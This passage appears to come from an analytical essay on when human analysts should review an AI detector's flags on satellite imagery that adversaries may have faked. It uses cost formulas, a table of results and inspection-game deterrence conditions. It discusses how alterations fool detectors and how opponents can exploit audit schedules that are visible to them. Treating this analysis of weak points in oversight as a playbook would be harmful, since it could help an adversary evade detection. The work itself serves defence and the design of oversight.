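$$q\,c\,H > D + (1-q)\,w\,M + S$$

In this formula, $q$ is the share of flagged products that an opponent has fabricated, and $H$ is the harm a false report would do. $D$ is the harm from delay, $w$ is the chance that an analyst wrongly rejects a correct product, $M$ is the harm from losing that product, and $S$ is the cost of the analyst's time.

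In the example, $q$ is 2% and $c$ is 0.5 after the analyst has seen the detector's answer. Even if analysts never rejected a correct product and their time was free, a false report would have to do more than 100 times as much harm as a delay for review to be worthwhile. That could easily be the case for an estimate of a bomber fleet, but a missile warning to a pilot could easily fall short. Review also does more harm than good if wrongly rejecting reports does more harm than catching fabrications prevents.

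An agency can reduce the harm from wrong rejections by treating an analyst's disagreement as a reason to investigate. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending such cases to an independent second clinician.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how many manipulations get through each day under different assumptions. The two values of $c$ are for analysts who have seen the detector's answer and analysts who read blind. The last column adds blind reading of the priority discards to ordinary checks of flagged images.

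| $f$ | $c$ | Full automation | Check flagged images | Also read priority discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 18 | 13.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 12 | 9 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 12 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Reading the priority discards helps in every row of the table, and checking flagged images never removes more than half of the successful manipulations. In the original example, reading a priority discard catches more than checking a flagged image as long as the priority sites hold at least two of the six concealments.

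The amount of protection is much less certain. The weaker reviewers stop only a tenth of the successful manipulations when they check flagged images. A better detector could do more than any of these review arrangements. If alterations fooled it only 20% of the time, four would get through without review, the same number as with the original detector and the best arrangement.

A better detector also makes review harder to justify. If two of the 300 flagged images are successful fabrications instead of six, analysts catch one a day, and wrongly rejecting just one correct detection in 300 cancels out that benefit. If the alterations that still fool the detector also fool people, $c$ falls as well. Strigini and colleagues' example suggests that improving the detector helps most on difficult cases. Reducing the software's misses tenfold on easy cancers lowered the overall miss rate only from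 18.9% to 18.7%, because the doctors found most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowered it to 17.1%.

### Does review deter deception?

Review can also reduce $A$ if the risk of exposure persuades an opponent not to try. Suppose the opponent gains $G$ from an undetected manipulation and loses $L$ from an exposed one. If $d$ is the chance of detection, the attempt is not worthwhile when $(1-d)G - dL \le 0$, which means:

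$$d \ge \frac{G}{G+L}$$

To deter an adversary, the agency needs a 50% chance of detecting the manipulation if exposure would harm the adversary as much as success would benefit it, but only a 20% chance if the harm would be four times the benefit.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state deciding whether to break an arms control treaty. Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and someone who may want to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control problems in the 1960s. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a version in which an inspection catches a violator only some of the time. The chance of detection is then the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, as in $v \times c$.

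In the example, analysts who check every flagged image catch half of the successful fabrications, which deters an opponent who would lose at least as much from exposure as it would gain from success. With blind reading, a loss of a quarter of the gain is enough to deter it. But a random audit deters a single concealment only if the loss from exposure is about 120 times the gain. An audit could deter a month-long campaign much more easily, although the opponent might benefit for weeks before anyone discovered it.

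A more robust detector does not change the condition if a failed attempt costs the opponent nothing. If each attempt costs $K$, however, the share of detector-fooling alterations that the agency must catch falls to $(G-K/f)/(G+L)$. With $G$ and $L$ at 10 and $K$ at 1, that share is about 42% when 60% of alterations fool the detector and 25% when only 20% do. Better detectors and human review can therefore work together to deter deception when disguises are expensive.

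An opponent can also respond by choosing a different target. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, studied this problem at a medical centre where software raised more than 30,000 alerts a day about access to patients' records. Their model assumes that violators know the audit policy and weigh the gain from each violation against the chance of being investigated. The chance that auditors check an alert is roughly the number of alerts of that type they can check divided by the number that arrive. The model randomly varies which types of alert get priority, so that violators cannot pick a type that auditors always leave until last.

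*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) points out that earlier models, including Yan and colleagues', fix the priorities before anyone knows how many alerts will arrive. A fixed plan could work badly when an opponent floods the queue.

Keeping the review schedule secret also helps. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a limited number of inspections and whom the other side can observe. Suppose an agency can check one of two days' images, a check always catches manipulation, and the opponent would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. If the opponent can see whether the agency used its check on the first day, the agency should use it that day with a probability of one third, according to von Stengel's formula. The opponent's expected gain is then a third of what it would gain by succeeding. If the opponent cannot see this,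 the agency can choose either day with equal probability, and the expected gain falls to zero.

A check cannot deter an opponent who doesn't know about it. An agency could announce that analysts regularly read important images without help from a model, while keeping the sites and dates secret. It would also have to continue these checks after a year in which they found no manipulation. Avenhaus shows that when checks produce damaging false alarms, an inspector who expects good behaviour is tempted to stop checking, which makes cheating attractive again. The inspector can solve this problem by making a credible commitment to continue.

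The comparison with arms control is weakest on the size of $L$. A state caught breaking a treaty may face sanctions, but one caught painting fake fighters on its own airfield loses little more than the paint and the usefulness of the trick. If $L$ is a tenth of what the opponent would gain from success, the agency needs a detection rate of 91%. $L$ may be larger if exposure draws attention to something the opponent badly wants to hide, but the agency may prefer to keep its discovery secret to watch what the opponent does next.
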